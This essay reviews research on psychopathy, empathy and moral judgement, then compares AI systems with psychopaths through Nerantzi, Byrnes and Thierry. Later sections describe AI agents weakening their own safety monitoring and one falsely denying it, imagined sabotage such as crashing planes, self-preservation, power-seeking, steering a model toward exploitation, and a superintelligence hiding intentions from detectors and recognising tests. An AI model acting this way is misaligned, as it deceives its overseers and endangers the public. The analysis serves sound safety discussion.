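Some people who show little empathy may be able to show more when asked. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic adults and a comparison group while they watched films of a hand being hurt. The researchers also hurt the participants' own hands in the same way, to see how each brain responded to real pain. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the results.

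When the psychopathic participants simply watched the films, their brain activity overlapped less with their response to real pain than it did in the comparison group. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the film was feeling, the overlap was similar in both groups. In a related 2017 experiment, Arbuckle and Shane showed 22 parolees pictures of people in pain. When the researchers asked them to increase their concern, the parolees, including those with high checklist scores, showed more activity in areas associated with affective empathy.

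Burghart and Mier also cite an experiment with a conflicting result. Jean Decety and colleagues asked 121 imprisoned men to look at painful situations and imagine either themselves or someone else in them. Psychopathic men had a weaker brain response than the other prisoners only when they imagined someone else. An instruction to empathise therefore doesn't always produce a normal response. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* acknowledges that the brain activity is also open to interpretation. A person told to imagine an injured hand may just remember how an injury feels, without feeling any sympathy for the injured person.

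Behavioural tests suggest a similar gap between what psychopaths can do and what they do unprompted. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits take another person's perspective about as well as others do when explicitly asked to, but considerably worse when they aren't asked. Newman's account would attribute this to a failure of attention. Burghart and Mier discuss the related idea that psychopaths can empathise but seldom have a reason to, because another person's feelings rarely matter to their goals. Either way, some of the harm they do comes from not using an ability they have.

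### Which emotions are reduced

Psychopaths differ from other people more in some emotions than in others. They tend to be low in warmth and high in angry hostility, and those with strong Factor 2 traits may lash out when they feel threatened or frustrated. Burghart and Mier found that psychopathy overall correlated with slightly less personal distress at other people's suffering (r = −0.14), but people who scored high on self-centred impulsivity reported more of this distress than others. Personal distress is focused on oneself and can lead a person to escape or lash out instead of helping.

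People with psychopathic traits may also respond differently to pain. A 2025 review by Alshukri and colleagues examined whether they tolerate pain better and have less empathy for others in pain. *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026), from Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, suggests that if so, they may not fully appreciate how much they hurt people. That is plausible, but a person can know that something hurts others without finding it painful.

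Some psychopaths may also have emotions they fail to recognize. Burghart and Mier found a modest correlation of 0.21 between psychopathy and *alexithymia*, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. The Max Planck Society's *Psychopaths* gives the example of someone who experiences emotional tension only as physical discomfort. Such a person may be wrong when they say they feel nothing.

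The popular picture of the psychopath as an emotionless calculator therefore doesn't match the people researchers study. Many of them react less to threats and to other people's distress, and care somewhat less about others, at least when nobody asks them to care. But a man can score 30 on the checklist largely because of impulsivity and rage, and he may have more emotion than he can control.

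## Whether moral restraint depends on feeling

Many psychopaths react weakly to other people's distress, and many do a lot of harm. Some philosophers argue from these observations that morality depends on emotion. If they are right, an agent without the relevant emotions will lack moral restraint, however intelligent it is.

### The sentimentalist argument

*Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgement rests on emotion. David Hume gave the classic argument for it in 1740. Moral beliefs lead people to act and hold them back, but Hume thought reason alone could do neither. A thief can work out by reasoning how to open a safe, and that the theft will ruin the owner. This knowledge will stop the thief only if he cares about the owner, or about something else that the theft would damage. Hume concluded that morality must draw on feeling.

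Rosenberg Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, describes a modern version by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz holds that believing murder is wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel disapproval of it. People need not feel anything each time they think of murder, but on his view someone who watched a murder and felt nothing would not really believe it was wrong. Prinz imagines a woman, Mary, who grows up alone without any moral feelings and then reads the great moral philosophers. She could work out which acts break which principles, but Prinz thinks she would not yet have a moral belief of her own.

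Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that Nichols thinks people learn many rules from their culture, and that emotion gives some of those rules special force. To test this, he asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. Most rules of etiquette lapse if the host waives them, but participants tended to think this was wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Those who were more easily disgusted were more likely to think so.

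In 2009 Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and also asked whether the spitting had a bad effect on anyone. They found that 71% of participants thought it did. When they measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks in advance, it no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong under different customs. Beliefs about harm may therefore explain Nichols's result better than disgust does.

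Psychopaths seem to offer sentimentalists stronger evidence, but the argument's premises and its conclusion are open to doubt. The argument is that psychopaths lack moral emotions and fail at morality, so morality appears to need those emotions. The first premise is only partly true, since the best evidence suggests a modest reduction in concern for others. The second is ambiguous, because people can fail at morality by not knowing what is wrong, by not caring, or by not restraining themselves. Even if both premises were true, some other deficit could explain the moral failure.

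### Rationalist replies

Rationalists hold that moral understanding and motivation depend mainly on the ability to reason. *Psychopathy* (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018) cites Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett as philosophers who have defended this view using the example of psychopaths.

Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths are poor at practical reason, the ability to turn aims into sensible action. They drop their plans, repeat choices that no longer bring rewards, and overlook anything unrelated to their current goal. Someone who cannot reliably look after their own interests may fail in their duties for the same reason. This argument fits the impulsive side of psychopathy well but explains callousness less well, because many disorganized and impulsive people feel terrible about the harm they do.

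In 2002, Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people have trouble working out what others feel, yet many are conscientious, and some are unusually strict about honesty and fairness. If morality required empathy, we would expect them to be amoral. Kennett concluded that moral agents must care about acting as reason requires, which autistic people can do and psychopaths do not.

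The comparison between autism and psychopathy depends on which part of empathy is missing. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys in four groups: boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys, boys with other conduct problems and a comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could take another person's perspective about as well as the comparison group, but reported less fear and less empathy for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble with perspective-taking, but reported as much empathy for victims as the comparison group. Autism seems mainly to impair reading other people and to leave concern for them largely intact. Kennett's example shows that a person can be moral without being good at reading others, but it doesn't show that a person can be moral without caring about them.

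Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own emotions, affects about one in ten people in the general population and is more common among autistic people. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani reported in 2014 that people with more of this trait were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. Being willing to make that sacrifice is very different from tending to harm people for gain. Most people who cannot name their feelings are not callous, so restraint does not seem to require emotions that a person can recognize and describe. But an emotion can affect people who cannot name it, so alexithymia is weak evidence about what would happen if the emotion were missing.

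### What Blair's offenders got wrong

The best-known evidence that psychopaths misunderstand morality comes from the *moral/conventional task*, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s to study children. An experimenter describes a child breaking a rule, for example by hitting another child or by talking in class without raising a hand. The experimenter then asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. By age four, most children say hitting would be wrong anywhere, even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts someone. They say talking out of turn is wrong only where a rule forbids it.

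In 1995, James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders. All twenty had faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths tended not to.

Later accounts disagree about which mistake the psychopaths made. In 2007 the philosopher Neil Levy wrote that for psychopaths "all offences are merely conventional", so that hurting someone is no worse than double-parking. But Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, cites the page where Blair reported that the psychopaths treated conventional rules as if they were moral ones, which surprised Blair. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes the result the same way and calls it "somewhat mysterious".

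| Group | Is hitting still wrong if an authority allows it? | Is talking out of turn still wrong if an authority allows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | No |
| Psychopaths, in the mistaken account | No | No |
| Psychopaths, in Blair's study | Yes | Yes |

Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to seem reformed, and so insisted that breaking any rule was always wrong. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed. The other offenders presumably wanted to make a good impression too, yet they still distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. Perhaps the psychopaths did not realize that it sounds odd to condemn talking in class even if the teacher allows it. Sackris points out that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction, which is very little evidence for a general claim about psychopaths.

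In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl changed the task so that participants could not do well by calling every act wrong. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the offenders to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they did this.

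Levy objects that in this version the researchers asked offenders what most people would think, which an anthropologist could answer about a foreign culture without sharing its morals. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Although total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, offenders with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers traits such as lack of remorse, did somewhat worse. The study is good evidence that psychopaths know which acts other people consider morally wrong, but weaker evidence that they consider those acts wrong themselves.

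Most of the evidence now suggests that people with psychopathic traits are not morally blind. Rosenberg Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, which found only subtle and unreliable differences in moral judgement between people with and without these traits. But Sackris goes too far in saying that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. Blair found a similar pattern in 1997 in children with psychopathic tendencies, and Levy cites a study in which young people with high psychopathy scores could tell the two kinds of rule apart but could not reliably say which rules an authority could waive.

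Rosenberg Larsen doesn't think this refutes sentimentalism. If psychopaths' emotions are weaker than other people's but not absent, a sentimentalist should expect their moral judgements to differ only slightly. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a small difference in judgement could have many causes.

### Knowing, caring and refraining

A person can know that an act is wrong without caring, as a swindler might. A person can also care and still fail to refrain, as when a parent hits a child in a rage and regrets it at once. Others don't care but refrain because they fear prison. For the argument about AI, the safeguard that matters is refraining from wrong acts, but most studies of psychopaths' moral psychology have measured whether they know which acts are wrong.

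Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. Psychopaths look like counterexamples because they often say the right things about morality but seem unmoved. An internalist can reply that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements and only repeat what other people say. This reply is circular if the only evidence for it is that psychopaths are unmoved. Levy offers a version that researchers could test. He predicts that if researchers asked the right questions and gave them no reason to make a good impression, psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them.

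Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, tried to separate judging an act from choosing it. They gave 102 French students, 91 of them women, ten dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In one, poisonous fumes threaten 53 hospital patients, and someone could divert the fumes into a room where a single patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they found acceptable. Each ten-point increase on the scale for callous and manipulative traits was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of saying they would sacrifice the one person.

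This fits the idea that such traits affect choice more than judgement, and it may explain why earlier studies had mixed results, since some measured judgement and others measured choice. But the students were describing imaginary actions, few of them can have been psychopaths, and the effect of the total psychopathy score was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Tassy and colleagues also analysed the two questions separately, so their results don't show that the effects differed. The earlier results may also have been mixed because different psychopathic traits have opposing effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four facets of Hare's checklist had contrasting relationships with decisions in such dilemmas.

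Researchers call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian" because it saves the most lives, but people may choose it without caring about saving lives. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a model that separates the possible reasons. *C* is the probability that a person decides by the consequences. If they do not, *N* is the probability that they follow the moral norm. If they do neither, *I* is the probability that they prefer to do nothing. In a dilemma where a norm forbids an action that would save more people, the chance that they choose the action is

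*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Suppose *C* is 0.2 and both *N* and *I* are 0.5. The chance of choosing to act is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 40%. It would rise to 50% if the person cared more about the outcome, raising *C* to about 0.33, or cared less about the rule against killing, lowering *N* to 0.25. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with a single dilemma of this kind, so they also use dilemmas in which acting would do more harm than good, or in which the norm requires action. Gawronski and Ng think people with psychopathic traits are more likely to care less about causing harm than to care more about the greater good.

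The kind of harm may matter too. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies. In the first, 40 adults rated how acceptable it would be to say things like "You better watch your back" to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (*r* = 0.35), but they did not give significantly less weight to physical harm on a standard questionnaire. The second study used matched scenarios that varied whether the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither, and it had similar results. The samples were small, but the findings suggest a gap in moral judgement that tests about killing and injury would miss. Most people know from explicit rules that they shouldn't injure others, but they may depend more on a sense of how bad fear is to see why they shouldn't frighten someone.

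### Losing emotional capacities as an adult

If restraint requires emotion, adults who lose emotional capacities through brain damage should become callous. People with vmPFC damage are the obvious group to test, because neurologists have described some of them as having "acquired sociopathy" or "pseudopsychopathy". EVR, for example, lost respect for social conventions after his surgery.

Such patients do have trouble responding to others. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which they were worse at recognizing fear and disgust in faces and had weaker bodily reactions to pictures of people in pain. In one experiment, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they shared money. Healthy people gave more to partners they believed were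 suffering, but people with vmPFC damage did not.

Their moral choices also change, though not in every case. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. In the hardest cases, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a group of villagers, the patients were more willing than others to do the harm. In easier cases, where healthy people agreed that the harm was wrong, the patients agreed too. They still had moral standards, but they seem to have been less influenced by an aversion that makes most people hesitate.

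Scheffer and colleagues tested whether these patients avoid empathy when they have a choice. They compared 13 people with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 with no brain damage. In one task, participants saw 40 photographs of child refugees. Before each one, they chose whether to focus on the child's feelings and write about them or to describe the child's appearance. In the other task, they chose between reporting their own reaction to a picture and judging how another person would react. The table shows how often they chose the empathic option.

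| Group | Child's feelings | Other person's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 47% | 33% |
| Other brain damage | 44% | 33% |
| No brain damage | 37% | 31% |

The researchers had predicted that the vmPFC patients would choose empathy less often, but the patients did not. In a separate paper, the same team found no evidence that people with amygdala damage were less motivated to empathize than comparison groups. These groups are too small to rule out a modest difference. The participants also gave up almost nothing by choosing empathy, and a person who chooses to concentrate on a child's feelings may not succeed in sharing them.

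Even so, people with vmPFC damage may differ from psychopaths. In some experiments, psychopaths could empathize when asked but did not do so unprompted, whereas these patients seem willing to try but less able to succeed. Their misconduct also tends to differ. In *The roles of orbital frontal cortex in the modulation of antisocial behavior*, Blair (2004) distinguishes reactive aggression, a response to frustration or threat, from instrumental aggression, which serves a goal, as in a planned robbery. He links the orbital frontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, to control of reactive aggression. On this account, damage there should increase reactive aggression but not instrumental aggression.

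Damage to other emotional regions of the brain can leave a person's morals largely unchanged. Sackris mentions a man whose conception of morality did not change despite extensive destruction of his limbic system, a group of structures that includes the amygdala. The woman whose amygdala damage stopped her from remembering unpleasant material better than other material still said how much she disliked it. These cases show that an adult can lose important emotional signals without becoming callous. They don't show that restraint survives without any emotion, because none of these people had lost all of it.

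### Learning restraint in childhood

Emotion may matter more while a person is learning not to hurt others. It has this role in Blair's violence inhibition mechanism, and *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes the victim's distress as a punishment for the child who caused it. A child who was never bothered by that distress would not learn from it, although parents could still teach the rule and enforce it in other ways.

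In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. One had been run over by a vehicle, and the other had had surgery to remove a brain tumour. Like people injured as adults, both had normal basic intelligence, behaved badly socially and were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions. But they also lied and stole, and showed little guilt. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, the two reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as young children do, whereas people injured as adults can usually explain moral rules normally. Both had grown up in stable homes, and their siblings had no such problems, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

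The contrast suggests that an adult with vmPFC damage can draw on moral knowledge from before the injury, while a child with similar damage may never fully acquire it. But there were only two patients, and their injuries may have affected more than emotion. If the vmPFC tracks the value of things, early damage would make it harder to learn from any reward or punishment, including a scolding or a lost toy. The cases therefore fit a general learning failure as well as they fit Blair's more specific account.

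Early learning does not protect people completely either. EVR was injured as an adult and knew how he ought to behave, but his conduct still deteriorated badly. Some signal from the vmPFC evidently helps adults act on what they know. Losing it made EVR unreliable but not cruel.

A lack of emotion is therefore probably not enough to make someone harm others callously. The person must also want something that the harm would help them get, and have nothing else, such as habit, principle or fear of being caught, to hold them back. KD, the man who lost his motivation after two small strokes, had no such drive and mostly neglected himself. Emotion probably helps people acquire moral restraint more than it helps them keep it, but the evidence comes largely from comparing a few people injured in infancy with others injured as adults.

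## The comparison of AI with a psychopath

If callous harm requires both a motive and a lack of feeling, anyone comparing AI with a psychopath has to consider the AI's goals as well as the feelings it lacks.

In a 2023 essay republished by Bangor University, Thierry calls a machine without emotion, empathy or a moral compass "the perfect psychopath". He accepts that engineers can build such a machine to reason well, but he thinks it still could not measure the emotional damage that a rational decision might do.

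In several of his examples, a program moves from giving advice to acting. A program that now explains how to build a conservatory might later hire the builders and pay them out of the owner's budget. One that now suggests improvements to a company's finances might collect debts and transfer money to maximize profits, "with no limits on how to do this". But in that example the missing limits cause most of the damage. A human debt collector with ordinary feelings could also ruin families if his employer gave him the same instruction and fired anyone who went easy on debtors.

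Thierry also imagines sabotage. An AI might crash every plane in the air, about 22,000 at any time, or fake an attack on a country with nuclear weapons to provoke retaliation. A lack of emotion could explain why the AI wouldn't stop itself from crashing planes, but not why it would try to. Without emotions, it would feel neither pity nor hatred for the passengers, so it would need some goal that the crashes served.

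### Nerantzi's amoral calculators

Nerantzi compares one kind of AI with one kind of psychopath, and she does not think the two are literally alike, since psychopaths are conscious human beings who can choose their own goals. These limits make the comparison easier to defend. The AI is the rational agent of standard textbooks, which selects the action it expects will best achieve its assigned goal. The psychopath is "subclinical", meaning that he scores very high on the callous and manipulative traits of Factor 1 but only slightly high on the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2. Such people can plan ahead, lead fairly normal lives and often succeed in white-collar jobs. Nerantzi calls both "amoral calculators" and likens them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory.

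Nerantzi starts from the claim that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion help people tell right from wrong and motivate them to act accordingly. She holds that psychopaths and AI both lack these emotions, psychopaths because of an impairment and AI because it cannot feel anything at all. Both can still work out how to achieve their goals, and for both the best action is whichever one does so, whether or not it is moral or legal. An agent whose only goal was to win at chess would blackmail its opponent if that worked. Nerantzi adds that both can fake the emotions they lack. For example, a customer-service chatbot can detect that a customer is angry and reply soothingly without sharing the anger.

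Most psychopaths seem to care somewhat less about others rather than not at all, so the psychopath in this argument is more extreme than the evidence supports, and may be rare. Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* cites research on "successful" psychopaths, who keep their careers and avoid prison. Their amygdalas appear to work normally, and unlike criminal psychopaths, they do not lack fear. Having fear does not mean they have compassion, so they could still be short of moral emotions. But if the psychopaths who plan best have the most ordinary emotional reactions, we can learn little from them about what a highly competent agent with no emotions would do.

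Nerantzi is mainly interested in what the comparison implies for blame. Criminal courts hold psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can choose not to do it. Some philosophers object that people without moral emotions cannot really respond to moral reasons, so it is unfair to blame them. Most scholars who write about AI likewise deny that an AI could be responsible for a crime, partly because it has no moral emotions.

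Nerantzi wants the debates about machines and psychopaths to treat a lack of moral emotions consistently. If it does not excuse a psychopath, it cannot by itself excuse a machine. The machine might still escape blame for another reason, such as being unable to suffer, which would make punishment pointless.

### Which psychopathic traits an AI could have

Scoring an AI on Hare's whole checklist would not make sense, because several of its 20 items, such as juvenile delinquency and many short marriages, apply only to humans. A better approach is to take the main traits one at a time and ask what would produce each in a machine.

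A psychopath acts out of self-interest, whereas an AI agent usually pursues a goal set by its developer or user. It may therefore do harm entirely for somebody else's benefit, as Thierry's profit-maximizing program would. An AI could still protect itself without valuing itself, whether because it cannot finish its task once switched off or because it has picked up self-preservation from stories in which people and robots fight for their lives.

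A psychopath's need for stimulation has no obvious counterpart in current AI systems. A chatbot does not get bored when nobody is using it, because it is not running. Developers could create something like this need by rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar situations, as some have done to make game-playing programs explore. Such a program might take needless risks for novelty, but only while the reward encouraged it.

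Impulsivity is easier to imagine in an AI. Nerantzi's calculators are by definition not impulsive, but a language model can act before it has checked whether the action is safe, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks more than careful ones. *Computational Dysfunction* compares the impulsivity of language models with that of psychopaths, partly by looking for the trouble with passive avoidance that Newman studied. People who call AI psychopathic may therefore have opposite faults in mind, either carelessness or calculation.

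Dominance brings people status and deference, and many enjoy it for its own sake. An AI has no evolutionary history of competing for rank, but it might still seek control over money, computers or people because control helps with almost any goal, or it might imitate the domineering people described in its training data.

The best evidence concerns manipulation, which requires understanding other people but not sympathizing with them. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, made the language model Llama 3.3 70B more exploitative while leaving most of its understanding of people intact. The model answered 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative and entitled character and once as an honest and kind one. Berg and Lulla then identified the features, or separate components of the model's activations, that differed most between the two sets of answers, and amplified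 the top three, which had labels such as "manipulation and control". The table shows the effect on scales from 1 to 5.

| What the scale measures | Unaltered model | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard for others' feelings | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Caring about others and wanting to help | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Understanding others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 |
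| Selfish or harmful choices in 12 scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 |

The altered model was more likely to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work. But its choices did not change in a game where it could lie to a trusting partner for gain. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on different mechanisms.

But the game may be a poor test of lying. When the researchers told the unaltered model to be Machiavellian, its average in the 12 scenarios rose to 4.83, which is possible only if it also became much more deceitful in the two scenarios that tested deception. Yet its choices in the game stayed the same. All of these results also come from one model's answers about imaginary situations.

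A model can acquire psychopathic traits from very little training. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained leading language models on questionnaires about the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items made the models' answers on other tests more like those of antisocial people. So little training could hardly teach a whole character, so the models had probably already learned the elements of one from human writing. Lulla and colleagues also studied 318 people and found that a central link between the three traits was a tendency to enjoy other people's suffering. Enjoyment is an emotion, so even in humans these traits involve more than a lack of feeling.

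A lack of feeling matters most for remorse. If remorse has to hurt, an AI that feels nothing cannot have it, however well it apologizes. But remorse also leads people to repair the harm they have done and avoid repeating it. A machine could do this without suffering if it recorded the harm and gave similar actions a lower value. Many chatbots do not do this. Their developers fix the model's parameters before release, so an apology in one conversation changes nothing in the next unless the system stores a note about the mistake.

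### Byrnes's argument from search

Byrnes reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Thierry or Nerantzi, and from different premises. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities, to be a ruthless sociopath unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. He uses the term for an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits from doing so, and does not care who lives or dies.

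Byrnes begins by asking how a machine could do something very difficult, such as running innovative companies for years or founding new fields of science. It could not do so by acting at random, so it needs some way to find the right actions. He knows of only two methods that could work. One, which he calls consequentialism, is to have preferences about the future and search for actions that satisfy them. The other is to imitate people who already know what to do.

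Byrnes thinks search leads to ruthlessness because it will use any means that achieves the objective. If the objective is to make somebody happy, a powerful search will look for whatever is most likely to do so, which might be drugging them by force. If an AI loses points whenever somebody catches it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says researchers who built such systems before language models dominated the field know this behaviour well.

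Humans also search for ways to get what they want, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes credits the social instincts that evolution gave them. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines an elderly woman alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter. Nobody will find out how she treats her daughter, but he expects more than 90% of people in her position to comfort the daughter. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent of these instincts into a machine, a problem he works on himself.

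Byrnes argues that language models avoid ruthlessness in a different way, because they get nearly all their abilities by imitating human writing, and most humans are not ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take a machine far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry between 30,000 BC and today with no outside help, but Byrnes thinks the models would get stuck. To progress, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, and he believes that only a search for results could provide it. Over the centuries, that search would increasingly shape the models, and the influence of the people they had imitated would shrink.

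He concludes that superintelligence will depend on search, whether it develops from language models or replaces them, and will therefore be ruthless by default.

The argument applies equally to a machine with feelings. An AI that felt delight at every step towards its goal could still drug people to make them happy. A machine that feels nothing can also be harmless. Byrnes accepts the use of ruthless search to play chess or design computer chips, where it has few ways to hurt anyone. On his account, the danger depends on what the goal leaves out and how many ways the machine has to pursue it. Thierry's climate example fits this account well. The AI reduces the number of humans because its goal mentions the climate but not people.

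Byrnes thinks human social instincts make people safer because they change what people want, though these instincts may well work through emotions. If he is right, an unfeeling AI that aimed at people's welfare would be safer than one with deep feelings that aimed only to win.

### Replies to Byrnes

One reader of the essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training. If models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, Byrnes is wrong that they mainly imitate. And if they stay considerate despite that training, search may not lead to ruthlessness as reliably as he thinks.

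Byrnes replied that the amount of computing power is the wrong measure, because reinforcement learning might use most of it and still mainly draw out abilities that the model got from human writing. He would definitely be "confused" by a model that had learned by reinforcement alone, with no human writing, and was not ruthless. He would probably also be confused by a model that still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. Ordinary language models fit neither description, so the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence against his view. This also means that his prediction is hard to check before somebody builds the kind of system he fears.

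Other readers suggested that a model that starts from human writing might keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. Developers could help by continuing to train its character alongside its abilities, which one reader thought was more likely than not to work. Byrnes answered that open-ended learning needs some standard of success, and that a machine trained on that standard for long enough will end up pursuing nothing else. His answer assumes that the standard doesn't include character, but the reader had proposed including it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that human writing contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate how a character like its own should behave, and might do so in a way people would not want.

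Another objection is that people evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and the easiest way to seem like one may be to be one. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep track of both the pretence and the truth, and would probably lose the friends. Developers could put similar pressure on an AI, and can also examine its internal activity and test it in staged situations. Byrnes thinks pretence is emotionally tiring for people but not intellectually hard, so a superintelligence would manage it easily and would recognize the tests. He adds that training a model against a detector of bad intentions may teach it to hide them. The disagreement depends largely on whether the people checking AI systems can improve as fast as the systems do, and neither side has shown whether they can.

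The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is his claim that imitation is limited. As one reader pointed out, people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would invent things too. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating someone who knows a subject, but not at imitating how that person learned it. This claim is about how current models work, and it might not hold for better ones.

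### How AI systems have behaved so far

Before Berg and Lulla altered the model they studied, it scored near the bottom for callousness and gave the most caring answers the scale allowed. If a lack of feeling were enough to make an agent act like a psychopath, the model should have scored high. This is only modest evidence, because psychopaths can also say what a considerate person would say. How an agent acts during real work is more informative.

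According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no "satisfying explanation". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

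Callous agents would recognize a harm to somebody and not care, whereas agents with poor stopping would carry on with a task when something should have interrupted them, as Newman thought psychopaths do. The reports fit poor stopping better, because the agents were doing routine work and had no apparent reason to hurt anyone. They don't fit it perfectly, because the agents did consider whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. The false denial looks more like a psychopath's lie, although it could also have been a mistaken account of what the agent had done. None of this has to be explained by a missing feeling, since employees with ordinary emotions also sometimes interpret their instructions to suit themselves when they are keen to finish a job.

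### Moral competence as a test for feeling

If psychopaths fail at certain tasks because they lack certain feelings, a machine that succeeds at those tasks might have the feelings. Novelli proposes using such tasks as a practical test of whether a machine has moral standing, meaning that its interests count. He argues that people may have to choose between harming one human and harming several machines long before anyone can be certain what machines feel.

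Novelli's main example was moral conversation. He argued that psychopaths contradict themselves because they use moral words without grasping their emotional meaning. Hare met an inmate who claimed that his murder victim had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". Novelli compared this with a Google chatbot from 2015, which answered "the fact that you have a child" when somebody asked it what was immoral. He concluded that the machines of the time had shown no evidence of feeling, but that people should treat a machine that reliably succeeded at moral reasoning as though it had moral standing.

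Current language models discuss right and wrong fluently. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing on the subject, so they can use moral words as people do whether or not they feel anything. Their fluency would be good evidence of feeling only if a machine without feeling would probably lack it, but a machine trained on this writing would probably be fluent even without feeling.

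Novelli considered one way of talking well without feeling, a program imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Novelli dismissed it because, by one calculation, a table that used the storage capacity of the universe would cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. This limit rules out the table but not a language model, which learns general patterns and uses them to produce replies that nobody wrote in advance.

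The evidence from psychopaths is also too weak to support the test. In a study of imprisoned offenders by Aharoni and colleagues, total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders identified moral wrongs. If people with reduced feeling can pass the test, passing is poor evidence of feeling even in humans. The 2015 chatbot's failure did not show that it felt nothing either, because a program that struggles to hold a conversation will talk nonsense about morality whether or not it has feelings.

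Novelli also mentions experiments in which infants a few months old preferred puppets that helped others to puppets that behaved badly. The experiments need no language, so a machine that had never learned from human writing could take a similar test. Its developers would have to avoid rewarding it for choosing the helpful puppet, or its choice would show only that the reward had worked.

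## Whether to give AI emotions or something that does their work

If AI is dangerous because it lacks the emotions that restrain people, one remedy is to build those emotions into it, as Damasio and other researchers propose. Another is to work out what each emotion does for people and find another way to do it.

### Five emotional safeguards

At least five emotions help stop people from harming each other. None is fully reliable, and a machine might serve the same function as each without feeling anything.

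| Emotion | What it does | How it fails in people | What might do the same work in an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | Holds a person back before a risky or punishable act | Fades when they expect to get away with it | A forecast of harm that blocks an action above a set limit |
| Distress at another's pain | Interrupts an act that is hurting someone | Is weaker for strangers and large groups | A check for signs of harm that pauses the task |
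| Guilt | Leads a person to repair harm and not repeat it | Gives way to excuses | A lasting record of the harm that lowers the value of similar actions |
| Concern for approval | Keeps a person to shared norms, even in private | Makes them follow a cruel group or flatter a powerful person | A prediction of what the people affected would think if they knew everything |
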